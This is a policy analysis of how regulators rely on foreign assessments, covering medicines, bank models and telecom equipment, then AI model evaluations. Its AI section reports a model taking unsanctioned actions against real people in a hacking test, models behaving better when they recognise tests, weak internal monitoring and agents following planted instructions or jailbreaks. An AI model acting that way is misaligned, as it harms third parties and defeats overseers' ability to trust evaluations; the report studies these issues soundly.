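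The receiving regulator decides how much to check locally. WHO suggests confirming that the product is the same as the one assessed abroad and then assessing only what depends on the country, such as whether the medicine stays stable in the local climate, how the company will manage known risks and what the label says. A company can add a "bridging report" that explains why the benefits still outweigh the risks for local patients. WHO advises regulators not to test samples in a laboratory before registration, and to test random samples once the product is on sale.

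WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities* now allows 90 working days, or about 18 weeks, for a decision. In 2018 the target was 90 calendar days. Under the 2018 rules, time the company spends answering questions does not count toward the target.

The company's duties continue after registration. When the stringent regulator approves a relevant change, such as a new supplier or a shorter shelf life, the company has 30 days to submit it to the countries that relied on the original approval. It must also tell them if the regulator suspends or withdraws the medicine. Without these updates, a country could soon be relying on an assessment that no longer matches the product.

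### Results of the procedure

From its start in 2015 to mid-2021, the procedure handled 88 applications and led to 59 approvals of 16 medicines in 23 countries. Most of the medicines were for HIV, malaria, contraception or haemophilia, and 47 of the approvals used the EMA's assessments. Regulators said they had cut their assessment time by about 40% on average compared with their fastest national procedures. They had chosen to join the scheme, which may have biased their estimate, but the saving is plausible. Companies complained that some regulators still repeated inspections and laboratory tests.

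Use of the procedure has grown considerably since then. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) reports 243 registrations by October 2025, and agreements with 65 countries and the Caribbean Community. The median time to registration, including the company's own time, has not fallen overall. It was 110 working days in 2021, 76 in 2022 and 111 in 2025, still far less than the years that ordinary registration has often taken in sub-Saharan Africa.

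The fastest approvals were for lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection, and they show how quickly regulators can act when everyone prepares. The EMA assessed the drug through a special route for medicines intended for use outside the EU, and the company then applied to eleven African countries through the collaborative procedure. Zambia approved it in 12 working days, on 4 November 2025, and Zimbabwe in 18. The other nine had not reported a decision when Roldão Santos presented these figures.

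South Africa had received its own application for the drug in March, while the EMA was still assessing it, and approved it at the end of October, a few days before Zambia. Reliance saved Zambia a great deal of work, but a full national review started in March would have got the drug to its patients at least as soon.

However, the participating countries together completed only 243 registrations in ten years, about a quarter of the number of new medicines that reach Ghana's market in a single year. Many medicines in lower-income states are cheap generics that no stringent regulator has assessed, so local regulators have no assessment report to rely on.

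### How WHO chooses the authorities to rely on

Whether a regulator was labelled "stringent" depended largely on its links to the International Council for Harmonisation, a body that sets technical standards for medicines. Only links from before 23 October 2015 counted, so a regulator without them could not earn the label later, however good it became.

WHO has been replacing its "stringent regulatory authorities" designation with a list of "WHO-Listed Authorities", which regulators join based on demonstrated performance. According to WHO (2021), a country must request the evaluation, and its regulator must already be at maturity level 3 overall and meet the level 4 requirements for the functions it wants listed. WHO then examines how consistently the regulator performs those functions over time, and an advisory committee reviews the evidence and recommends whether to list it.

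An agency's first listing lasts five years. If WHO renews it, monitoring continues without a fixed end date, and WHO can remove an agency and publish its reasons. A listing may cover only some products or functions. WHO evaluated Indonesia's agency between August 2024 and November 2025 and listed it for vaccines. ANTARA's *Indonesia becomes first developing country with WHO WLA status* describes Indonesia as the first developing country listed for vaccine regulation. Because the listing is for vaccines, it is not evidence of how well the agency assesses cancer drugs.

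By December 2025 the list had 41 authorities from 39 countries (WHO, 2025). Past recognition still helps an agency get onto such lists. In July 2026, WHO named 12 medical device regulators to a transitional list, according to *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026). It drew the list from regulators its own programme already recognised and from the management committee of an international regulators' forum (WHO, 2026). WHO plans to evaluate them fully later. This is a practical way to start, but for now a place on the list is weaker evidence than a completed evaluation.

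WHO itself relies on other regulators' assessments in its "prequalification" programme, which checks medicines for UN agencies and other international buyers. WHO's *PQT/MED reliance on the work of national regulatory agencies* (2025) says that staff will read a newly listed authority's full reports for at least five products before considering whether they can stop. Ten agencies with long records, including the EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration, are exempt. A poorer country's regulator could copy this approach cheaply, reading everything at first and less once it knew how the other agency worked.

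Under WHO's policy, the regulators and buyers who use the list, not WHO, are responsible for that decision and its consequences.

### The contaminated syrups in The Gambia

In July 2022 a kidney specialist at The Gambia's main teaching hospital warned the health ministry that small children were arriving with failing kidneys. About 70 children died. On 5 October WHO issued a global alert about four syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals in the Indian state of Haryana. Laboratories had found diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol in the syrups. These industrial liquids destroy the kidneys, but they look much like the harmless solvents used in syrups and can cost less. Diethylene glycol has been killing patients since 1937, when an American medicine containing it caused more than 100 deaths.

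Neither WHO nor any stringent regulator had approved the syrups, and they had not been through WHO's collaborative procedure. The main foreign assurance was a licence from Haryana's drug controller, which allowed Maiden to make the four products for export only. Maiden also advertised that it met WHO's manufacturing standards, but Indian officials, rather than WHO, certify this in India. Regulators in Kerala, another Indian state, had previously found some of Maiden's medicines substandard.

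A licence of this kind is evidence about a factory and a recipe, but an importer cannot use it to check whether a particular drum of solvent was genuine. Haryana's inspectors visited the factory after the deaths and reported that the company had not tested its solvent for the two poisons. The products were also for export only, so there were no Indian patients whose doctors might have reported the poisonings first.

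India and The Gambia each relied on the other to check the cough syrups, and neither had done so. India's health ministry said that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them. The Gambia could not, because it had no laboratory for testing the quality of medicines, and it had to send samples abroad after children had died. The head of its Medicines Control Agency said that it normally prioritized malaria drugs, antibiotics and painkillers over cough syrups.

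The Gambia's own procedures also failed. A government inquiry found in 2023 that the syrups had not been registered with the agency as the law required, and the government dismissed the agency's two most senior officials. Registration would have given officials a chance to ask for the company's test results. But it might not have saved the children, because a company that had not tested its solvent could still have sent papers that looked complete.

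India disputed the cause. In December 2022 its regulator told WHO that the authorities had taken samples of the same syrups from the factory and that a government laboratory had found no contamination in them. WHO stood by the results from the laboratories it had used. A country without a laboratory has no good way to settle such a disagreement, and there seems little reason why it should have to accept the word of the exporter's government.

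In June 2023 India began requiring a certificate from an approved laboratory for every exported cough syrup. From July The Gambia required an independent company to inspect and test medicines from India before shipment. WHO published a test for the two poisons that starts with a cheap screening step, so only suspicious samples need expensive equipment. The Gambia's president also promised a national laboratory.

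Testing before shipment is still a foreign assurance, but a much better one, because someone tests the goods that will arrive. Testing a few batches at random would give far less protection. If 1 batch in 50 were poisonous, officials who tested 10 random batches would have only about an 18% chance of finding a bad one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). When a fault is rare and deadly and the test is cheap, it makes sense to test every batch of the riskiest products.

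The new export rules did not protect patients in India, where at least 20 children died in 2025 after taking another Indian-made syrup that contained diethylene glycol.

### Relying on another supervisor's check of a bank's model

In banking, a foreign authority may assess a model, since some banks set their capital with their own models under the Basel rules. A foreign bank that opens a subsidiary, a separate company with its own licence, often wants to use the parent group's models there too. The parent's "home" supervisor has validated these models, and the "host" supervisor, where the subsidiary operates, must decide whether that validation is good enough.

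At their simplest, the models estimate

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost after default × amount lent

Suppose the subsidiary has lent $100 million to small firms. The group's model, built mainly on European data, predicts that 2% of borrowers will default in a year and that the bank will lose 40% of each bad loan. The expected loss is $0.8 million. But if 5% of local borrowers default, and the bank loses 60% because the courts take years to let it seize a building, the expected loss is $3 million. (The rules for capital also cover unexpected losses, which makes the formula longer, but it uses the same two estimates.)

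The home supervisor may easily miss the error. It checks the quality of the data, compares predicted defaults with actual ones and examines who in the bank can change the model. If the subsidiary has 0.5% of the group's loans, and the model is right about all the others, actual defaults across the group will be 2.015% instead of the predicted 2%. The model is therefore very accurate for the group as a whole, but the host supervisor learns almost nothing from this about its accuracy for the subsidiary.

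The host supervisor usually has neither the group's data nor enough statisticians to validate the model. It may have only a few years of local defaults to compare with the model's predictions. It therefore depends on the home supervisor for information it can't easily produce itself.

Under the Basel Committee's *High-level principles for the cross-border implementation of the New Accord* (2003), the home supervisor should lead and supervisors should avoid repeating each other's validation work where possible, but the host supervisor remains legally responsible for the subsidiary. WHO's guidance on medicines divides responsibility in the same way, though the interests of home and host bank supervisors can conflict more sharply.

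A subsidiary may hold a third of a small country's deposits but only 0.5% of its parent's assets. Its failure would cause a national crisis in the host country but only one quarter of poor results for the parent. A home supervisor with limited staff will sensibly focus on the models that matter most to the group. In a crisis, it may also want the parent to bring money home just when the host needs it to stay. The host can therefore end up with too little attention and too little capital even if everyone acts in good faith.

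A host country with its own specialists can check foreign-owned banks itself, as New Zealand does. Australian groups own its four largest banks. In 2017 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand raised the minimum capital of Westpac's local subsidiary because it had used unapproved risk models. In 2019 the Reserve Bank stopped ANZ's subsidiary from using its own model for operational risk, the risk of losses from things like fraud and failed systems, after finding that the bank had not followed its approved model for years. Both subsidiaries had broken the host's rules, and only a supervisor that tracked which models they were using could have found this.

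Few lower-income states could copy this. But they can require the subsidiary to use the standard method instead of its own models. The standard method is cruder, but local staff can check it. A host that does allow models can compare the result with the standard calculation. The Basel Committee adopted a similar safeguard in 2017, when it decided that banks using models must hold capital against at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets calculated using the standard methods.

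There was good reason for this caution. In 2013, the Basel Committee compared how large banks' models rated the same borrowers. In the most extreme cases, the differences could move a bank's capital ratio two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. Supervisors had approved all these banks' models, so approval did not ensure similar ratings.

### The collapse of BCCI

A host country's regulator can also rely on a home supervisor that sees only part of a bank. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, grew to operate in about 70 countries, many of them poor. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were in Luxembourg, and the other main bank was in the Cayman Islands, but its managers worked largely from London.

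Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors. Managers invented borrowers, left deposits out of the accounts, and hid losses by moving loans between companies. An auditor or supervisor who looked at only one part of the group could find books that seemed to balance.

Luxembourg's supervisor was responsible for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), a group that did nearly all its business elsewhere, but had no power to supervise its holding company, which was not legally a bank. British law at the time allowed the Bank of England to accept a foreign supervisor's assurances about a bank based mainly abroad, and it relied on Luxembourg's. Lord Justice Bingham's *Inquiry into the Supervision of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International* (1992) criticised the Bank of England for leaving so much to Luxembourg when BCCI was really being run from London.

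In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries began meeting as a group to discuss BCCI. Sharing information gave them a fuller picture, but it could not show them the parts of the bank that none of them had examined. They closed the bank in July 1991, after its auditors reported massive fraud to the Bank of England. Depositors spent years recovering their money.

The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards for international banks. A capable authority in a bank's home country must supervise the whole banking group, and both the home and host authorities must agree before the bank opens abroad. If the host authority finds that a bank does not meet the standards, it may restrict the bank or keep it out. Even a small country can use this power, because its regulator does not need statisticians to find out who supervises the whole group.

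BCCI was a deliberate fraud, so the case is weak evidence of how often supervisors miss problems at honest banks. It does show that the number of supervisors is a poor measure of how well a bank is supervised.

### Telecom equipment, the easy case

Relying on a foreign assessment is much simpler for a mobile phone. The telecom regulator usually has to approve a new phone before the company can sell it. The company sends test reports, often from a foreign laboratory, and the regulator's engineers compare the results with national limits. The laboratory measures how much power the phone transmits on each frequency, whether it interferes with other equipment, and how much radio energy a user's body absorbs.

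These tests have numerical limits, and a second laboratory can repeat them. Millions of phones of one model have nearly the same hardware, and the standards last for years. An independent body can accredit a laboratory by checking its staff, equipment and methods against an international standard. A regulator with two or three engineers can therefore approve many products without owning a test chamber.

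Asia-Pacific countries have an arrangement for telecom equipment that separates reliance from recognition. In the first phase, a country accepts test reports from approved foreign laboratories but issues its own certificates. In the second, it also accepts the foreign certificates. Countries can choose to join only the first phase.

Even here, regulators have to check that the tests in the report match their own country's rules. American rules limit the energy a phone user absorbs to 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue. European rules allow 2 watts per kilogram for the head and trunk, but average it over ten grams, so a figure measured one way can't be compared directly with the other limit. Rules on the use of frequencies also differ. The United States lets unlicensed devices use 902 to 928 MHz, but mobile networks in much of Africa use part of that range, so a device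 that is legal in the United States could interfere with phone calls there.

Regulators also test products that are already on sale. In September 2023 France suspended sales of the iPhone 12, which had been on the market for almost three years. The French spectrum agency had measured radio energy absorption of 5.74 watts per kilogram for a phone held in the hand or carried in a pocket, above the limit of 4 for that kind of contact. Apple disputed the result but issued a software update for French users. The case shows that a certified phone can still fail a local test, and that its maker can change how it behaves through software alone.

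Regulators can also stop trusting laboratories for political reasons. In 2025 the US telecom regulator barred laboratories controlled by governments it regards as adversaries, including China's, from testing equipment for the American market. The regulator estimated that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of US electronics.

### Five conditions for sound reliance

These cases suggest five conditions, each of which covers a different way for reliance to go wrong.

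| Condition | HIV drug in WHO's procedure | Gambian syrups | Foreign bank's model | Mobile phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | Company shows it, down to the production unit | No one had shown that the batches matched the approved recipe | Same model, but different borrowers | Usually, until a software update |
| Same relevant risk | Mostly; climate and other medicines may differ | Yes, the poisons are deadly anywhere | Often not | Mostly; frequencies and limits differ |
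| Full reports | Yes | No | Often only in part | Yes |
| Trustworthy assessor | Long record or WHO evaluation | Doubtful | Usually competent, with other priorities | Accredited laboratory |
| Local check | Label, stability, random tests later | None before the deaths | Possible with the standard method | Samples from shops |

**The product has to be the same.** An assessment is evidence only about the product assessed. WHO therefore defines sameness down to the production unit, and companies have to report later changes. In The Gambia, the poison came from a batch that didn't follow the recipe in the paperwork.

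A good assessment may focus on risks that matter less in the country that relies on it. For example, a bank's model may use accurate European data and still give the wrong answer for borrowers in a country with slow courts. The regulator has to know local conditions to notice this, since the foreign assessor had no reason to study them.

**Full reports.** A regulator that sees only the decision cannot know which doubts the assessors had or what they left out. In the past, WHO prequalified some medicines through a short route based on a stringent regulator's approval. It then found that it could not help countries register them through its collaborative procedure, because it had no full reports of its own to share.

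A trustworthy assessor must be competent, honest and reasonably concerned about the people who will use the product. The third requirement is easy to overlook. Luxembourg's supervisor had little at stake in most of BCCI's markets, and Haryana's officials had licensed syrups that would not be taken in India. WHO's listing process tests competence well but cannot directly measure how much a regulator cares about exports.

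**A local check.** The other four conditions can seem to be met when they are not, and a fault may also appear after the assessment. The relying country therefore needs a way to detect problems in its own market, which need not be expensive. In The Gambia, a doctor noticed the deaths, and a faster route from his ward to a laboratory might have saved some of the children.

Strength in one condition can sometimes offset weakness in another. An importing country that distrusts the foreign licence can have every batch tested, as The Gambia now does. But checking the label locally cannot make up for a report that nobody was allowed to read, and a detailed report does not help if it covers a different product. Counting the conditions met and treating four out of five as a pass is therefore a mistake.

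### Whether reliance builds or wears away local skill

WHO argues that reliance frees scarce staff for tasks that no foreign agency can do, such as following up side effects, testing medicines on sale and inspecting local factories. Some evidence supports this. Regulators in the collaborative procedure said they had learned from the stringent regulators' reports, and some adopted the international application format in the rest of their work. WHO also mentions procedures in which the EMA and the Swiss regulator let experts from other countries observe and take part in their assessments.

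Staff at an agency that relies on foreign assessments may lose the practice that makes them experts. Someone who reads only finished reports sees how an expert resolved each problem, but never has to find the problem in 2,000 pages of raw evidence. After ten years, the agency might have nobody who can tell when a European report is wrong, even if many of its staff can summarise one. It would then be approving reports it could not check, while remaining legally responsible for its decisions.

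There is little evidence on the question. By mid-2021 Namibia had approved the most medicines through the procedure, with nine, followed by Zimbabwe with seven and Tanzania with five. Zimbabwe and Tanzania have reached WHO's third maturity level, though Namibia has not, so an agency can rely heavily on foreign reports and still be capable. But these numbers are small, and a capable agency may simply be better at using foreign reports. Nobody seems to have measured what assessors could do before and after their agency began to rely on others.

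The effect of reliance on a regulator's funding may matter as much as its effect on practice. Companies may object to paying the full application fee for a short review, and WHO tells regulators to plan for this so that reliance does not damage their finances. A finance ministry might also conclude that an agency needs fewer assessors if it relies on foreign assessments. WHO, which has no control over national budgets, rejects this reasoning and says that countries should use reliance to maintain and build local capacity.

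Reliance frees staff for other work only if an agency has enough assessors to reassign some of them. An agency with twelve assessors and a long backlog can move four of them to market surveillance. But if it has only two assessors and no laboratory, there is nobody to move, and reliance may be the only way it can make decisions at all. The Gambia in 2022 was much closer to the second position.

An agency can maintain its skills by continuing to do a few full assessments. If it receives 200 suitable applications a year, its staff might fully assess ten of them before reading the foreign agency's reports, and then compare the results. They would get practice with raw evidence and learn where the foreign agency is strict or lax, and which of their own mistakes they could have corrected by reading the foreign reports. The ten assessments would perhaps take several people a few months, and a manager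 with a backlog will be tempted to skip them every year.

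## Relying on foreign evaluations of AI models

A medicines regulator that relies on a European assessment receives the full report, with the company's consent. Governments receive no equivalent report for a new AI model, so their staff have to gather what they can from what developers, foreign institutes and outside evaluators publish, mostly for other readers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 illustrates how much they can learn this way, because outsiders have examined it more closely than most models.

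### What outsiders can read about Claude Mythos 5

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its safeguards and the results of the company's own tests. The company chooses the tests and seldom publishes the questions or full transcripts. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for an overall judgement about its models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. The report's case on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have hidden strong abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company now rates the misalignment risk as low, up from very low in February, and that it disclosed a model it has no plans to release.

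The UK institute published an incident report on 4 August about Mythos 5's behaviour in a hacking test, and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed parts of the risk report. Companies that signed the EU code of practice must send the EU AI Office a model report, with their risk assessment and reasons for going ahead, before they sell a model in the EU. They only have to publish a summary, and only if it would help people assess or reduce systemic risks.

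| Document | What it adds | What a foreign ministry still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's test results and a description of safeguards | Usually the questions, most transcripts and details of the training data |
| Anthropic's risk report, August | An overall rating, the argument for it and some known weak points | Specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring, among other redactions |
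| UK incident report, August | What the model did in a hacking test with safeguards off | How it behaves with them on |
| METR's review, October | An outsider's opinion of the rating | The withheld examples that shaped that opinion |
| Model report to the EU AI Office | Potentially the fullest account, for EU officials | Nearly all of it |

The available documents on Mythos 5 contain a fair amount about how it attacks computer networks and almost nothing about whether it gives sound medical advice in Amharic. The risk report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Much of its argument on misalignment concerns Anthropic's internal use of its own models, which matters to Ethiopia only indirectly. The documents therefore give good coverage of the risks that vary least between countries, but poor coverage of fraud and errors in public services, where a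 small state most needs evidence.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Suppose a health ministry buys a chatbot for its clinics and finds a foreign evaluation in which the underlying model scored well at refusing dangerous requests. The supplier may be running a later version than the one tested, since developers often update a model without changing its name. The supplier will also have written its own system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. An instruction to always give nurses a direct answer could make the chatbot less likely to refuse dangerous requests than the model was in the foreign tests.

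The tools a chatbot is given can also create weaknesses. If the chatbot can read messages from patients, an attacker can hide instructions in one, and foreign testers who gave the model no messages to read could not have found that weakness. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model from the system that a supplier builds around it, and point out that one model can be used in many systems with different risks. Most frontier evaluations cover the model rather than the system.

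Safeguards can also differ between groups of users. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the contractor conversations that The Next Web describes. A foreign institute could have tested the filters well without learning anything about how the model would behave in those 133 million conversations.

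A government could just as easily make the opposite mistake with the UK hacking test and overestimate the risk. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The model had internet access, which the institute no longer provides as standard, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5. The result is a serious warning about what the model may do in those conditions, but it doesn't measure how often a customer's chatbot will misbehave.

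Open-weight models are much easier to match to the versions that were evaluated. An evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files, and a ministry can compute the hash of its own copy. If the hashes match, the files are identical. The ministry may still run a compressed version to save on hardware, or add its own prompt and tools, but it knows which model it started from. With a closed model, it has to rely on the developer to say which version it is using.

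### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

The redactions in Anthropic's risk report remove more than trade secrets. In the public version, Anthropic concedes that its monitoring does not cover all use of AI agents within the company and that there are simple ways to disable it. It describes the specific weaknesses only in the private version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is a sensible precaution, but readers of the public version cannot tell whether the weaknesses are trivial.

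Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the private version of Anthropic's risk report when they reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

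How a government should respond to a "low" risk rating depends on why the risk is low. If safeguards keep it low, a more capable model with the same safeguards might also be safe. But if the model is not yet capable enough to be dangerous, the rating might no longer hold for the next release. A ministry that read only the public report might misinterpret a correct rating.

The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. They did make minor changes to wording, points of clarification and some of the methodology after its feedback. Although their published verdict was unflattering, readers still have to trust that they would have published a harsher one.

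METR later got much better access, but it could not publish much of the evidence it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its own research. The company then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check METR's interpretation of it, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

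Developers and reviewers sometimes disagree, so both are worth reading. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In the original version, METR concluded that the February risk report did not adequately support this claim; it later updated the review. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

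Evaluations of AI companies can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR found that none of the four companies' redactions had removed information important to its conclusions. An official who cannot see the private evidence can at least look for such a statement and be more careful with reports that lack one.

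Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to basing safety standards on opaque judgement at all. She argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that others could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might undermine human control. A medicines agency can rely on a confidential report from its European counterpart partly because both agree on what a good trial looks like. If AI evaluators share no such standard, a ministry might not know how much of an evaluation to believe, even with the full report.

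### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an oddly tidy scenario or a company that does not seem to exist. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, even a complete and honest evaluation can reach the wrong conclusion.

Suppose a model misuses its access in 20% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of tests, evaluators will see misuse in only 8% of runs (0.4 × 0.2). If its successor recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will see misuse in 2% of runs. The successor will look four times as safe, although it misuses its access just as often in real tasks.

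The aftermath of the UK hacking incident shows how hard this is to rule out. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that both saw newer models behave better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' greater awareness of being evaluated. If Anthropic and one of the world's strongest testing institutes cannot settle this question, a ministry with a few analysts should not expect to settle it from their published reports.

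Choosing a Chinese model would not avoid the problem. The research lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness rose from near zero to almost the American level within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

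Evaluators with access to a model's internals can partly test whether its good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising a test and found that the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Outsiders could try the same on open-weight models. Evaluators with only black-box access can make tests resemble real work and keep monitoring the system after deployment. Officials reading a foreign report should check how often the model mentioned being tested, and give less weight to good behaviour if the testers did not look for such mentions.

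### The 2026 dispute over access

Foreign evaluations also depend on the foreign evaluator having access to the model. In 2026 the US government showed that it could interrupt that access and could also withdraw the models themselves.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An executive order of the same month disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing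 in practice.

By mid-July the White House was also deciding which organisations could use the most sensitive models, according to a CNBC report described in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The partner lists for two restricted programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, reportedly now needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

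In September the restrictions began to affect Britain's testers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, which left out the UK institute. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated purpose was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. An official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they’re American companies".

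Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month.

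The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days between the first report and the reversal. The reason for the change is unclear. The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to.

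The American position is defensible. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that has it early increases the risk of a leak, and a government will naturally want to repair its own networks first. A delay of a few weeks does little harm if the testers then get proper access. But the three models of 22 September were already on sale when the request became public, so the institute could no longer test them before release.

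Britain has the best-funded government testing body in the world, and its prime minister met President Trump at the United Nations two days before the story broke. A lower-income state has neither advantage. It never had early access to models, so its loss is indirect. If a ministry in Lusaka plans to use British reports, it needs the UK institute to receive the model. That depends on the developer's goodwill, which in turn depends on the White House. Zambia has no say in any of these decisions and may not learn of a problem until an expected report fails to appear.

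The June withdrawal is the more worrying precedent. A clinic service that relied on just one of those models could have stopped working for its foreign users overnight. No foreign evaluation would have warned the health ministry, because the risk came from the exporter's government, not the model. A ministry could require its supplier to keep a second model ready, but it would then need evidence about both. An open-weight model avoids this problem because no government can recall a copy the ministry has already downloaded. However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the most detailed government evaluations of those come from the United States.

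### American evaluations of Chinese models

These evaluations come from CAISSI, which published them under its earlier name, CAISI. It sits within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency.

In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The evaluators ran the downloaded weights on their own servers, not through DeepSeek's app. They concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. In one test, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

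Later evaluations focused on capability. In November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this open-weight model from Moonshot AI was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier. Evaluators estimate this kind of gap by combining benchmark scores into one measure of capability, plotting the best American models by release date, and finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* lists mathematics, software engineering and natural science as DeepSeek V4 Pro's strongest areas.

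The gap in months between open and closed models depends on the tasks tested. On cyber tasks alone, the UK institute estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was four to seven months behind closed models. With the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every five months, closed models would be completing tasks about 1.7 to 2.6 times as long, which is a large difference in skill. But a gap of months also means that open models should match today's closed ones fairly soon, which may matter more to a government preparing for misuse.

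The British and American institutes jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The American models were unnamed, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

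An obvious objection to relying on evaluations by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is that the US government wants American models to win. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told CAISI to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions. When CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation appeared, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted, though for countries such as Kenya, American AI is also foreign. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on them, and the first heading in its recommendations is "Build the American Alternative".

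In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the DeepSeek evaluation a political hit piece and complained that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. This is a fair point against anyone who cited the evaluation as proof of such things, but it does not apply to the jailbreaking result, which concerns a different weakness. Researchers at the American company Cisco had already reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek R1 blocked none of the 50 harmful prompts in their test. Because the weights are public, a sceptical government can repeat the jailbreaking tests itself, which it cannot do with a closed American model.

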